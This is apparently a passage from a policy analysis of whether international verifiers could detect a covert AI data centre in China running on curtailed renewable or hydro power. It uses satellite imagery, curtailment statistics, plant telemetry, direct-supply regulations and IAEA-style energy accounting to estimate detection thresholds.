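To tell curtailment from unrecorded use, a verifier would need to know whether a plant was running when its recorded output was low. Satellites can sometimes show whether a plant is running, but the verifier would also need the plant's recorded output for that moment, which China does not publish.

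### Turning turbines

The European satellite Sentinel-2 photographs the ground in several colours, each at a slightly different moment, so a turbine blade appears in different places across the colours if it is moving. Epoch AI used coloured streaks produced by the same effect to tell which cooling fans were running at Horinger. For *Site monitoring and activity detection of wind turbines* (2024), Gärtner, Wehner and colleagues at the German Environment Agency trained a neural network to recognise these differences in blades and their shadows. The abstract gives no accuracy figure.

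Even a perfect detector could miss partial curtailment, because a wind farm that the grid operator has ordered to half output may keep all its turbines turning with the blades angled to catch less wind. From above, it could look much the same as a farm at full power.

Timing is another problem because Sentinel-2 passes only about every five days, always in the morning, while wind surpluses in northern China tend to be largest on winter nights. If clouds spoiled half the images, a verifier would have about 36 a year. For a farm that was turning half the time, an estimate from 36 images could easily be anywhere from 33% to 67%.

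Radar satellites work at night and through cloud. Hoeser, Bachofer and Kuenzer (2026), in *Global Offshore Wind Infrastructure*, compiled radar records for 15,606 offshore sites from 2016 to 2025. Outside the European Union, the typical gap between images was 12 days. Their software labelled each image by the stage of construction or operation with an F1 score of 0.84, where 1 means no missed cases or false alarms. That score does not measure whether blades were turning. The sites are also at sea, while most of China's surplus is inland.

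Wakes behind offshore farms may also show whether turbines are running, since a running turbine takes energy out of the wind and leaves calmer water behind it. But even experts often struggle to mark where a wake ends, according to *Long-range near-surface wake signatures of offshore wind farm clusters*. The method depends on how the sea surface looks, so it would not work for onshore farms such as those in the Gobi Desert.

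### Solar panel temperature

A working solar panel converts part of the sunlight it absorbs into electricity. If the panel is disconnected, that energy becomes heat instead. In four months of measurements at a university in southern Spain, Osama and colleagues found that disconnected panels were 3.67 °C hotter than working ones. Panels at a farm that was officially curtailed but secretly supplying a data centre would therefore be slightly cooler than disconnected panels.

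Satellites cannot yet measure panel temperature accurately enough to show curtailment in a single image. pv magazine's *Satellite breakthrough enables accurate panel-scale temperature mapping for solar farms* (2026) describes a method that a team from Tsinghua University and other Chinese institutions tested at solar farms in Xinjiang and Sichuan. The satellite's pixels are 1 km across, so the team had to separate the panels' heat from that of the ground between them. In the warm season, typical errors were 3.7–8.6 °C, compared with 10.8–18.9 °C for a conventional method. The estimates were 2–3 °C too low on average, and the results were worse in winter because of long shadows and snow.

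Averaging many images would reduce the errors if they were random. Getting them down to half of the 3.67 °C difference would take 4 to 22 images. If the grid had curtailed only a third of the farm's output, the difference would be about 1.2 °C and the number of images would rise to between 37 and 200. Averaging cannot remove a constant bias, but comparing the farm with a similar one nearby at the same moment might.

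Newer satellites should make it easier to separate panels from bare ground. Friedland (2026) lists commercial thermal instruments with pixels of 30 and 70 metres. Analysts would still have to correct for solar panels giving off less heat radiation than natural surfaces at the same temperature. The Tsinghua team found that ignoring this made panels appear about 10 °C too cold.

### Rivers, reservoirs and spillways

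Hydropower needs a different calculation because a reservoir can store water for months before the dam uses it. The analyst estimates how much rain and snowmelt reached the river, adjusts for any change in the reservoir's level, and calculates how much electricity the remaining water could have generated. The difference between this estimate and recorded generation includes spilled water, unrecorded use and floods that were too large for the turbines.

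Rainfall is a poor basis for estimating spill because spill is now a small share of what Chinese dams could produce. A 10% error in a rainfall model of hydropower in Sichuan and Yunnan would be about 60 TWh a year, more than the highest estimate of the two provinces' spill. Rain also changes output a lot from year to year. Guizhou's share of clean power rose more than any other province's in 2025, and Myllyvirta and Qin attribute much of the increase to wetter weather.

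Measured river flow is more useful, because water leaving a reservoir must go through the turbines, over the spillway or through some other outlet. Suppose a gauge below a dam measures 300 cubic metres a second while a satellite image shows the spillway is closed. With a drop of 100 metres and turbines that are 90% efficient, the station should be producing about 265 MW. If it reports 200 MW, 65 MW is unaccounted for. A 5% error in the flow measurement would explain only 13 MW of that.

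Water released for farms or through gates near the bottom of the dam could account for some of the rest. Many stations also carry water through a tunnel to turbines several kilometres downstream, so a gauge between the dam and the turbines would miss it. The test also relies on analysts telling an open spillway from a closed one in satellite images, and published accuracy figures for that are hard to find.

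The reservoir's level matters less over short periods. For a lake of 50 square kilometres above the same dam, a 10 cm error in the level equals 5 million cubic metres of water, or about 1.2 GWh, which averages 5 MW over ten days.

River gauges usually belong to the government under suspicion. Where a river crosses a border, as the Lancang does when it becomes the Mekong, downstream countries can measure the flow themselves. But their gauges show only what left the last dam in China, not what happened at each dam above it.

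This method does not work for small stations. Those that supplied bitcoin miners in Yunnan probably provided about 2 MW each. With a 100-metre drop, a station of that size needs only about 2.3 cubic metres of water a second, the flow of a small stream.

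## Whether a fall in reported curtailment would reveal the scheme

Weather-based estimates cannot separate output that the grid refused from output that someone used off the books. A data centre running on surplus power should lower the official curtailment figure, but only if officials record the change at the plants. Even then, a 1 GW site would move China's national rate by only about an eighth of its change over the past year.

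### Four ways to record the same output

Suppose a province's wind and solar farms could generate 60 TWh in half a year, about 4% of China's total. They generate 54 TWh and lose 6 TWh to curtailment, so the reported rate is 10%. If a covert 1 GW data centre then takes 4.3 TWh of the surplus over a private line, the farms' real output rises to 58.3 TWh and real curtailment falls to 1.7 TWh.

What the public sees depends on whether official generation includes the extra output, and on whether the grid company recalculates the curtailed amount:

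| Treatment of the 4.3 TWh | Recorded generation (TWh) | Recorded curtailment (TWh) | Sum of the two (TWh) | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No data centre | 54.0 | 6.0 | 60.0 | 10.0% |
| Output metered, curtailment recalculated | 58.3 | 1.7 | 60.0 | 2.8% |
| Output metered, curtailment left as it was | 58.3 | 6.0 | 64.3 | 9.3% |
| Output not metered, curtailment recalculated | 54.0 | 1.7 | 55.7 | 3.1% |
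| Output not metered, curtailment left as it was | 54.0 | 6.0 | 60.0 | 10.0% |

If officials meter the output and recalculate curtailment, the rate drops by 7 percentage points. The electricity accounts also gain 4.3 TWh of generation with no matching recorded use. Both changes would be evidence of the site.

In the bottom row, the published numbers don't change, and this can happen without anyone inventing a figure. If the grid company measures a farm's output at the grid connection, it misses the electricity sent over a private line and still counts it as lost. Weather-based estimates of missing output don't change either, because they use the same metered output.

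Metering the output without recalculating curtailment would count the same 4.3 TWh as both generation and curtailment, making their sum 7% higher than the weather allowed. The sum would be 7% too low if curtailment were recalculated but the output went unmetered. Hirth's German model was wrong by as much as 11% of potential wind output in its worst test year, so an analyst might notice a 7% discrepancy but could not be sure it wasn't model error.

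The official figure may also stay the same because the site uses output that officials never counted as curtailed. The official rates for the first half of 2026 imply about 122 TWh of curtailment, a third of the 360 TWh that Qin and Shearer estimate. A 1 GW site that drew on counted and uncounted losses in proportion to their size would reduce the official volume by only 1.5 TWh, even if all records were honest.

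### The effect on China's national rate

Suppose officials did record everything, and the site used only output they had been counting as curtailed. According to Sxcoal's *China renewable energy capacity, output rise in H1*, wind farms generated 598.4 TWh in the first half of 2026 at a utilisation rate of 90.9%, and solar plants 655.5 TWh at 91.4%. Dividing output by utilisation gives potential output of 658 TWh for wind and 717 TWh for solar, or 1,376 TWh together.

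A 1 GW site would lower the combined curtailment rate by 0.3 percentage points, from 8.8% to 8.5%. A 100 MW site would lower it by 0.03 points, which could disappear when the regulator rounds to one decimal place.

The effect is larger if all the power comes from one source, because the regulator reports wind and solar separately. A 1 GW site would lower the wind curtailment rate by 0.7 percentage points or the solar rate by 0.6. If the solar rate leaves out rooftops, as the 2018 statistical rules suggest, the drop could reach 1.1 points, because large stations make up only 696 GW of the 1,272 GW of solar capacity.

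Reported rates have been changing much faster than this, although sources disagree on the rates for the first half of 2025. *China faces rising renewable energy curtailment* (samatharenigunta, 2025) gives 5.7% for wind and 6.6% for solar, while The Japan Times (2025) reverses the two figures. The Japan Times is probably right, because Solarbe Global's *China Adds 212GW Solar Capacity in H1 2025* (2025) quotes an official who put solar utilisation at 94%. That fits a curtailment rate of 5.7%, whereas 6.6% would have rounded to 93%.

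Wind curtailment therefore probably rose by 2.5 percentage points in a year, to 9.1%, and solar curtailment by 2.9 points, to 8.6%. If the numbers are swapped, the rises are 3.4 and 2.0 points. The combined rate rose by about 2.7 points either way.

While curtailment is rising this quickly, a covert site would slow the rise without causing a fall. The combined rate would have gone from about 6.2% to 8.5% instead of 8.8%, and an outsider who saw only the 8.5% would have no reason to think it should have been higher.

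### The smallest site that would stand out

A verifier can only notice a change that is larger than the changes that happen anyway. A common rule of thumb is to take notice of a change at least twice the usual size, since random variation produces one that large only about 5% of the time. This gives the smallest site that would stand out:

site's demand = 2 × usual yearly change in the rate × potential output ÷ hours in the period

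The Chinese government's annual review for 2021 gives a sense of how much a province's wind utilisation usually changes from one year to the next. Between 2020 and 2021, it fell from 95.3% to 89.3% in Qinghai and from 93.0% to 91.1% in western Inner Mongolia. It rose from 89.7% to 92.7% in Xinjiang and from 93.6% to 95.9% in Gansu, and hardly changed in Ningxia or eastern Inner Mongolia. The root mean square of the six changes, an average that gives more weight to large ones, is 3 percentage points.

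No comparable figures exist for single Chinese plants, so the last row of the table uses an assumed 10 points. Curtailment at one plant should vary more than across its province, where local breakdowns and line repairs average out.

| Level | Potential output in half a year | Usual yearly change | Effect of a 1 GW site | Smallest site that would stand out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, with changes as large as in 2025–26 | 1,376 TWh | 2.7 points | 0.3 points | 17 GW |
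| China, with changes as small as in 2021 | 1,376 TWh | 0.4 points | 0.3 points | 2.5 GW |
| Province | 60 TWh | 3 points | 7.2 points | 830 MW |
| One 500 MW project | 0.41 TWh | 10 points (assumed) | Needs ten times the project's output | 19 MW |

A 17 GW site would hold about 13 million H100s and a 2.5 GW site about 1.9 million. Both numbers exceed the estimated number of untraceable chips worldwide. The national curtailment rate is therefore useless for finding a covert site, even if China's curtailment became as stable as in 2021, when the national wind rate changed by 0.4 percentage points and the solar rate did not change.

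The growth of the fleet has made detection harder. In 2021 China's wind farms generated 656 TWh and could have generated about 677 TWh. A 1 GW site running all year on curtailed wind would have used 8.8 TWh and lowered that year's curtailment rate by 1.3 points, three times the actual change.

Provincial figures are more useful. A fully recorded 1 GW site would lower a province's curtailment rate by 7.2 percentage points, just above the 6 points needed to stand out. But the site would have to use nearly three-quarters of the province's reported surplus, which is difficult because the surplus comes in bursts. In a province with twice the potential output, a site would have to be twice as large, at 1.7 GW, to reach the 6-point threshold.

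A site must also draw more power to be noticeable when curtailment rates are volatile. From the first half of 2024 to the first half of 2025, Qinghai's solar curtailment rose from 8.8% to 15.2%, and Tibet's wind curtailment from 2.3% to 30.2%, according to samatharenigunta. If changes as large as Qinghai's were usual, a site in the 60 TWh province would need to draw 1.8 GW to be noticeable.

Comparing neighbouring provinces would not always help a verifier remove the part of this variation caused by shared weather and national policies. In 2021 it would have made Qinghai look even more unusual, because its wind utilisation fell by 6 points while that of Gansu and Xinjiang, on either side of it, rose by 2 to 3.

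A fall in reported curtailment could reveal the smallest load, in megawatts, at a single plant. But a 500 MW project's surplus averages only about 21 MW, so a 19 MW site would stand out only because it used nearly all of that surplus. The verifier would also need plant-level figures, which China doesn't publish.

A covert site lowers the curtailment rate once, when it starts, so comparing later years would not reveal it. The fall may also be gradual, because large data centres tend to open building by building. If a 1 GW site grew in equal steps over four years, the province's rate would fall by 1.8 points a year, which is less than its usual annual change.

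### Innocent reasons for a fall

**Batteries** store midday surpluses and release them in the evening. China had 153 GW of new-type storage, which is mostly batteries, at the end of June 2026, about 58 GW (61%) more than a year earlier, according to CPNN's *China's new-type energy storage capacity up 61 pct* (2026). If the new units stored two hours of output and charged from surplus power once a day, they would absorb 21 TWh in half a year, about as much as five 1 GW data centres would use in that time. The real effect was probably smaller because, according to Myllyvirta, storage operators have little incentive to run their units in the way that would help the grid most.

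New power lines can have an equally large effect. The ultra-high-voltage line from Changji in Xinjiang to Anhui province carried only 0.1 TWh of renewable electricity in 2018, its first year, according to the National Energy Administration's *2018年度全国可再生能源电力发展监测评价报告*. In 2021 it carried 17.3 TWh, about as much as a 2 GW data centre would use running at full power all year. Some of that came from new wind and solar farms rather than from electricity that would otherwise have been curtailed. People's Daily reported that China had 46 ultra-high-voltage lines in July 2026, including a new one from northern Shaanxi to Anhui.

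**Weather** that is poor for generation lowers curtailment. If weak winds cut the 60 TWh province's potential output by 3%, and half of the lost output would have been curtailed anyway, curtailment would fall by 0.9 TWh and the rate would fall from 10% to 8.8%. A 170 MW data centre would have the same effect. Heatwaves also lower curtailment by raising demand, and dry years do so by leaving more room on lines that wind, solar and hydropower share.

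Declared demand is growing fast. China used 258 TWh more electricity in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, the equivalent of 59 new 1 GW sites. People's Daily reports that internet data services used 44% more and vehicle charging and battery-swapping services 57% more. Some of this growth is near surplus power. The Japan Times reports that Qinghai is building very large data centres to use its wind and solar power. If officials recorded a covert data centre's use of surplus power, it would lower the curtailment rate exactly as much as a declared one, so the rate alone cannot distinguish them.

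Slower construction should also soon start to affect reported curtailment, since China added 72 GW of solar panels in the first half of 2026, down from 212 GW a year earlier.

**Changes in the rules or the data** can have a larger effect than any of these. If officials reclassified 4.3 TWh of losses, less than 4% of those they now count, from "system reasons" to "market trading", the reported rate would fall as much as if a 1 GW site had opened.

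Other statistics can jump too. The regulator's review for 2018 puts Xinjiang's use of renewable electricity at 57.4 TWh, or 26.8% of all electricity used there. The National Energy Administration's *2019 National renewable power development monitoring and evaluation report* (2020) puts it at 63.1 TWh, or 21.9%. Dividing each amount by its share gives total electricity use of 214 TWh in 2018 and 288 TWh in 2019, a rise of a third. The rise probably comes from a change of data source, because the 2019 methods note names the China Electricity Council's preliminary annual data, while the 2018 note names the statistics bureau and other recognised bodies. The 74 TWh difference is more than eight 1 GW data centres would use in a year.

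### China's improvement after 2016

China has already had one very large fall in curtailment. Gansu lost 43% of its potential wind output in 2016 and 4% in 2021.

| Wind curtailment rate | China | Gansu | Xinjiang | Jilin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | – | 43% | 38% | 30% |
| January–September 2017 | 12% | 33% | 29% | 19% |
| 2018 | 7.0% | 19.0% | 22.9% | 6.9% |
| 2019 | 4% | 8% | 14% | 3% |
| 2020 | 3.5% | 6.4% | 10.3% | 2.4% |
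| 2021 | 3.1% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 2.9% |

The provincial 2016 rates come from an official table for the first nine months of 2017, which lists each province's change from the year before. The comparison somewhat understates curtailment in 2017, because the nine months leave out November and December, when coal plants run for heat and wind curtailment is usually high.

A verifier using the 6-point threshold in 2017 would have raised alarms in six of the ten provinces with a listed change. Curtailment rates fell by 7 to 11 points in Jilin, Gansu, Ningxia, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Heilongjiang. In Xinjiang, the 9-point fall over those nine months came to about 3.1 TWh, enough to run a 480 MW data centre for the same period.

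A breakdown of the improvement by cause is hard to find, but several changes coincided. From 2016 the government set minimum running hours for wind and solar farms in the worst regions, and it later added yearly curtailment targets. New transmission lines also opened. Excluding the six long-distance lines from south-western dams, the ultra-high-voltage network carried about 16 TWh more renewable electricity in 2019 than in 2018. National wind curtailment fell by about 11 TWh that year. The extra transmission could have accounted for the whole fall, but new farms were also using the lines.

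Transmission does not explain the fall in Gansu's curtailment rate from 19% to 8% in 2019. The long-distance line from Gansu to Hunan carried 5.6 TWh of renewable electricity that year, down from 8.3 TWh. The regulator's figures imply that local demand did not grow either, staying at about 129 TWh. Renewable sources supplied 69.6 TWh of that, up from 62.5 TWh, so coal plants or other suppliers must have provided about 7 TWh less.

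A hidden data centre could have produced much the same figures. The regulator calculates a province's renewable electricity use by subtracting exports from generation and adding imports, rather than measuring it directly. If the farms' meters had counted electricity that went to a hidden site, recorded renewable use would also have risen without any growth in total recorded use. To tell the two cases apart, an analyst would need to check whether output from coal and other sources really fell by 7 TWh.

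Running hours are another check. When utilisation rises from 81% to 92%, farms should run about 14% longer if the wind is the same. In western Gansu, around Jiuquan, average running hours rose only 3%, from 1,792 to 1,840. In the rest of the province they fell by 4%. Recorded curtailment had dropped sharply while generation per turbine had barely changed. The table of records shows the same pattern for a hidden site whose output is not metered but whose effect on curtailment is recalculated.

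Weak wind is a more likely explanation in the west. Dividing running hours by Gansu's utilisation rate gives the hours that the weather would have allowed. For the Jiuquan area, these were 2,212 in 2018, 2,000 in 2019, 2,154 in 2020 and 2,245 in 2021. A single bad year followed by a recovery looks like weather. In the rest of Gansu the hours fell from 2,127 to 1,804 and had only recovered to 1,941 by 2021. New farms on poorer sites could explain that, and so could a less complete count of losses. (Both calculations apply the provincial rate to each area, so they are approximate.)

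### How much a fall should change a verifier's mind

In 2021, none of the 64 wind and solar rates in the government's review improved by as much as 6 points. The largest improvement was in Tibet's solar utilisation, which rose by 5.6 points. A large fall in curtailment would therefore have been much better evidence of a covert site in 2021 than in 2017, when such falls were normal.

As an invented example, suppose a verifier thinks there is a 1% chance that a province has a covert 1 GW site. If reported curtailment there usually changes by 3 percentage points over a period, a fall of more than 6 points has about a 2% chance of happening without the site. If the site existed and officials recorded its full effect, the chance would be about 66%. After seeing such a fall, the verifier should raise the estimate from 1% to 22%.

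If curtailment were falling everywhere, as in 2017, and six in ten provinces improved that much without a covert site, the same observation would raise the estimate only to about 1.6%. The estimate depends just as much on honest recording. If officials had only a one in ten chance of recording the site's effect, the estimate in the calmer period would rise to less than 4%.

The absence of a fall is even less informative. A state that kept the data centre out of its electricity accounts would probably also report the site's power as curtailed, so the verifier should expect a roughly steady rate whether or not there is a site.

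### Curtailment that stays high when it should fall

If the grid company keeps counting the hidden site's electricity as lost, the reported rate could eventually become implausibly high. In the province with 6 TWh of reported curtailment, a covert site uses 4.3 TWh, so the real surplus is 1.7 TWh. Suppose a new line opens with room for another 6 TWh at times when the farms have surplus power. Curtailment would fall to zero if the site did not exist. With the site running, the line takes the remaining 1.7 TWh, but the grid company still reports 4.3 TWh as lost, a rate of 7.2%, even though the line has spare capacity.

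A smaller line would give a much weaker signal. If it could carry 3 TWh, the curtailment rate should fall to 5% but would instead stay at 7.2%. That 2.2-point gap is smaller than the rate's usual yearly change in the province.

Real cases of persistent curtailment are common. In 2021, Qinghai's line to Henan carried 14.9 TWh of renewable electricity, but Qinghai's wind utilisation fell by 6 percentage points and its solar utilisation fell from 92.0% to 86.2%. The government's review doesn't give a cause, but developers had probably built new plants faster than the line could take their output.

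The official national figures for 2026 contained the same anomaly. The potential output of wind and solar plants grew by about 154 TWh in a year and hydropower output by 49 TWh. Demand grew by 258 TWh, so the grid should have been able to use all the extra clean power. Instead, official curtailment rose by about 46 TWh. A verifier who attributed that rise to a hidden user would be looking for an 11 GW data centre.

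Coal is a better explanation. Qin and Shearer report that generators still have to sign annual contracts for 60–70% of the coal power they delivered the year before, which commits much of the demand to coal in advance. Coal output rose by 3.4%, or about 82 TWh. This increase, the extra hydropower and the 107 TWh rise in recorded wind and solar output together cover 238 TWh of the growth in demand, and nuclear, gas and other plants could easily have supplied the rest. Myllyvirta reaches the same conclusion for the second quarter, when coal power rose despite strong hydropower and slower growth in demand.

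A verifier could use persistent curtailment as evidence only if they knew how much of it better management should have removed. In the modelling that Myllyvirta cites, a flexibly run grid needed almost no curtailment, so by that standard every province with a surplus would look suspicious.

Hourly data would allow a narrower test. A grid operator has little reason to restrict a wind farm when the line has spare capacity, nearby coal plants are running well above their minimum output and neighbouring farms are sending out all the power they can generate. If the records showed one farm losing output in many such hours, its owner would have to explain where the electricity went or why the turbines had stopped.

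## What a verifier could check at the power plant

A covert data centre running on one wind farm's surplus would change the readings on the farm's own instruments, though it would barely affect any published figure. Chinese wind and solar plants already send many such readings to the grid company's dispatch centre, which tells the plants how much to produce.

### Readings that plants send to the dispatch centre

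China's model grid-connection agreement for wind and solar plants lists what a plant's control system must report:

- the plant's power output and energy
- the power and energy passing through its main transformers
- the voltage on its busbars, the metal bars that join circuits in a substation
- the status of each generating unit
- signals from its switches and lines

The plant must also upload data from its weather instruments and its output forecasts.

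The most useful number for a verifier would be available power, which is what the plant could produce in the wind or sunshine at that moment, but it is not on the list. The agreement defines "available capacity" as the most a plant could produce given the condition of its equipment, so a wind farm with no broken turbines has full available capacity even on a calm day. A verifier would have to calculate available power from the weather readings.

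Suppose the wind would let a 200 MW farm produce 120 MW, but the dispatch centre orders it to send out only 40 MW. Ignoring losses, the instruments would show one of three patterns:

| What happens to the other 80 MW | Turbine output (MW) | Through the main transformer (MW) | At the grid meter (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The turbines never generate it | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| A private line takes it before the transformer | 120 | 40 | 40 |
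| A private line takes it between the transformer and the grid meter | 120 | 120 | 40 |

The data that plants already send would reveal a line that leaves after the transformer, because the transformer would carry three times what the farm exports. The data might not reveal a line that leaves before it. The dispatch centre receives the status of each turbine, but the agreement's list does not include their individual output. Status alone would not be enough to detect such a line, because a farm ordered to cut its output may keep all its turbines turning.

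The farm's computers normally log each turbine's output every few minutes. Each turbine's controller also keeps a running total of the energy the turbine has generated, which an inspector could read on the spot. A farm that doctored its logs would have to alter those totals too.

A verifier could also check the records from settling curtailment. When the dispatch centre cuts a plant's output, it must give the plant the reason the next day, and the two must agree on how much energy was lost. Both therefore hold a dated record of the cause and the amount. Comparing the two copies would help a verifier notice if officials had moved losses from one category to another, unless both parties had colluded.

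Actual contracts may differ from the model, and small dams like those that supplied bitcoin miners have no place in it.

### Lawful private lines

China now promotes direct supply, so a private line from a power plant to a data centre does not prove that the supply is hidden. But approved projects generate a lot of paperwork, which a verifier could look for.

The national notice of May 2025 set the rules for plants that supply a single user. "On-grid" projects also connect to the public network, while "off-grid" ones do not. Wind and solar projects that cannot connect because the grid has no room for their output may switch to direct supply after completing the required formalities. A year later, according to GMT8 Press' *Two departments* (2026), the government extended the scheme to several users sharing one project.

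On-grid projects must use at least 60% of their available output themselves, and that power must meet at least 30% of the user's demand. A data centre running at 100 MW all year could therefore lawfully buy up to 613 GWh of its 876 GWh from the public grid, and the grid company would bill it for that power.

The notice requires separate two-way meters for generation, the plant's own consumption, the user's consumption of the plant's output, and storage. It also forbids drawing power that bypasses them. Inner Mongolia's rules of September 2026, which cover projects with several users, are stricter. They require the grid company to install the meters, including one for each user, and they do not exempt off-grid projects. Local officials must check the finished project on site and report regularly on its operation.

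Inner Mongolia also requires the wind or solar farms in a shared project to combine their output and deliver it over a single line, so a second line would give a verifier reason to ask questions.

| Evidence | Lawful direct connection | Undeclared direct connection |
|---|---|---|
| Approval file | Names the user and gives the site's location | Missing, or names a different user |
| Meters | On generators, users and batteries | Probably none on the private line |
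| Purchases from the grid | Often large, if the project is on-grid | Possibly none |
| Unused output | Left out of the official curtailment rate in Inner Mongolia | Probably still reported as curtailment, along with the output the site uses |

The last row shows another innocent reason why reported curtailment might fall. When a wind or solar farm in Inner Mongolia with a large surplus converts to direct supply, the official rate no longer includes its losses, even if it still wastes the same amount of electricity.

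Green certificates, which prove that electricity came from a renewable source, would provide another record. GMT8 Press' *National Energy Administration* (2026) reports that grid companies and power exchanges are to collect the data used to issue them to projects outside the public grid. An operator hiding its output would have to give up the certificates for that output.

The list of lawful sites is still short. By the end of September 2026, authorities had approved 12 direct-connection projects for computing facilities, according to People's Daily Overseas Edition's *全国已批复算力设施绿电直连项目12个* (2026). In November, Caixin reported that the wind-turbine maker Envision had delivered the first phase of one such project in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. A verifier could visit all 12 in a few months. Visiting every site will get harder as computing grows. The energy regulator expects computing to use 800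 TWh a year by 2030, about 6% of China's electricity.

A state could also declare the private line but lie about what it supplies. A hydrogen plant is a plausible cover, because it uses a lot of electricity and Inner Mongolia gives hydrogen projects priority. But a real hydrogen plant using 100 MW all year would make about 15,000 tonnes of hydrogen, and the operator would have to store it, ship it or turn it into ammonia. If the meter showed the site using electricity but no product was leaving, the verifier would have good grounds for an inspection.

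### Physical signs near a plant

Large overhead **private lines** are easy to spot. Buried ones are harder to spot at wind farms, which already have many buried cables linking their turbines to the substation, typically at 35 kilovolts. One such cable carrying 400 amps delivers about 24 MW, so a single extra cable could supply a 20 MW data centre and would look like the others once the trench was filled in. A 100 MW site would need four or five cables, or an overhead line at a higher voltage.

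**Transformers** are harder to hide. The verifier should compare their capacity with the combined rating of the turbines, not with recorded exports. Every wind farm's substation looks too large for its exports, because a 500 MW project that exports an average of 75 MW still needs equipment for 500 MW. Capacity well above the turbines' rating could mean that the substation also supplies an electricity user, though it could also serve a neighbouring farm or allow for expansion.

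**Cooling equipment** is the best sign that a building holds computers, because nearly all the electricity they use turns into heat. Warehouses, workshops and control rooms at a power plant need little cooling. Data centres usually have rows of large fans or chillers outside, though some keep part of this equipment indoors.

**Batteries** are too common at Chinese wind and solar farms to mean much without their charging records.

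### What satellite images show about data centres

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tested how much an analyst can learn from ordinary satellite photographs of two large data centres whose locations were already public.

At one 100 MW site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, the analyst compared images with the developer's announcements. The company said in October 2024 that work had begun, and an image from the day before confirmed it. In April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the frame was only nearing completion in August. The company may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the images were good enough to catch a false or careless statement about construction.

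The local utility for xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, had said one substation had a capacity of 150 MW, so an analyst inferred that a new one of similar size would supply about the same. The utility's later statements were consistent with this, although the original substation was delivering 142 MW. Epoch AI's method of estimating power from cooling equipment gave a much wider range of 200–500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

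Colossus also shows how images can expose a breach of a limit. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at the site, although xAI had sought permits for only 15. After complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

The images could not show how many chips were inside, what kind they were or what they were computing. They were also more useful for tracking construction than operation, because little changes outside a finished building. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can find unknown data centres, since many look like any other large building. Smaller ones inside existing buildings may have no distinctive features.

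Searching around power plants avoids part of this problem, because the analyst already knows where to look. A large new building with rows of fans stands out more beside a desert wind farm than in a city's industrial district. A 10 MW site in a converted maintenance shed might still escape notice.

Thermal images could help a verifier check sites that run at night. The Federation of American Scientists suggests further research on them and mentions HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 that can show details as small as 3.5 metres. The Ajman plans spread 100 MW over 100,000 square metres, or 1,000 watts per square metre, about as much as strong midday sunlight. Much of that heat would leave as warm air or water vapour, so the roof would be cooler than this figure suggests, but the cooling equipment should be much warmer than the desert around it.

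### Lessons from nuclear accounting

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a long-established method for deciding whether a shortfall is suspicious. At each plant that handles plutonium or enriched uranium, inspectors check this sum:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The measured shortfall is almost never exactly zero, because every measurement has some error. Inspectors therefore compare it with its standard error, the typical size of the discrepancy that measurement error alone would produce. If they raise an alarm when the shortfall exceeds 1.65 standard errors, a plant with no real loss has a 5% chance of triggering it. A real loss must be about 3.3 standard errors for the test to have a 95% chance of detecting it.

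A large plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% has a standard error of about 80 kg. A thief or a cheating state would have to take about 260 kg before the test would reliably detect the loss. The IAEA treats 8 kg as enough for a bomb, so it also uses cameras, seals and frequent inspections. Large shortfalls can also occur without theft or cheating. In 2003, Japan reported that 206 kg of plutonium was missing from the accounts of its Tokai plant, about 3% of the total separated there since 1977. Officials attributed much of it to waste and radioactive decay.

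The same sum works for a wind farm:

electricity unaccounted for = turbine output − exports − the farm's own use − net storage − losses

Suppose a 500 MW farm without batteries has these readings for a month:

| Item | Energy (GWh) | Typical error (GWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Turbine output | 80.0 | 0.4 |
| Exports to the grid | 77.0 | 0.2 |
| The farm's own use | 0.5 | negligible |
| Estimated losses in cables and transformers | 2.4 | 0.3 |
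| Unaccounted for | 0.1 | 0.54 |

The combined error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, and 0.1 GWh is well within it. A covert user would have to take about 1.8 GWh in the month, a steady 2.5 MW, to be caught reliably. A change in the same project's curtailment rate would reveal a site only if it drew about 19 MW. The meters can detect a much smaller load because the sum of their readings does not depend on an estimate of how much the plant could have generated in that weather.

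Even this test would not enforce the strictest proposed treaty, because a 2.5 MW site could hold about 1,900 H100s, which at a third of full speed could reach 10^24 operations in only about 18 days. More months of data would help less than one might expect, because a meter that reads slightly low will probably do so every month.

Unlike plutonium, electricity also leaves nothing for inspectors to measure again if someone falsifies a month of meter readings. The running totals in the turbines are the nearest equivalent to a stock, so a verifier would want to read them at the start of an agreement and at each visit.

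### Forms of access

Wasil and colleagues distinguish what a country can learn on its own from what it can learn only with the other side's permission. A foreign government could try to obtain grid data by espionage, for example, or install measuring devices under an agreement. They warn that inspections may raise objections about privacy and sovereignty.

The comparison below uses an invented province with 150 wind and solar projects of 500 MW each, which could together generate about 60 TWh in half a year. The costs are rough assumptions, because published prices for this kind of monitoring are hard to find. They include $10,000 to fit a sealed meter to each of a project's 100 turbines and $100,000 for a visit.

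| Form of access | What the verifier gains | Rough cost | What the host might fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant-level data | Turbine, transformer and grid readings | A few million dollars a year, mostly for analysts | Attackers could find weak points in the grid |
| Sealed meters | Readings that the host cannot easily alter | $150 million for every project, or $10 million for ten | Foreign equipment could spy on plants or disrupt them |
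| Spot checks | Visits to plants chosen at random | $2 million for 20 visits | Inspectors could see unrelated sites |
| Inspections on request | Entry to a particular building | About $100,000 each, more if disputed | Rivals could use requests to enter military or commercial sites |

Data sharing is the least intrusive check, since plants already collect most of the readings. Under the model agreement, a plant needs the dispatch centre's consent to send live data elsewhere, and neither party may disclose the other's confidential information. But the confidentiality clause makes an exception for state rules, so China could authorise disclosure without rewriting every contract. To protect the grid, China could release hourly energy figures a month late and withhold the live state of switches and lines. Texas already publishes the output of individual units after 60 days.

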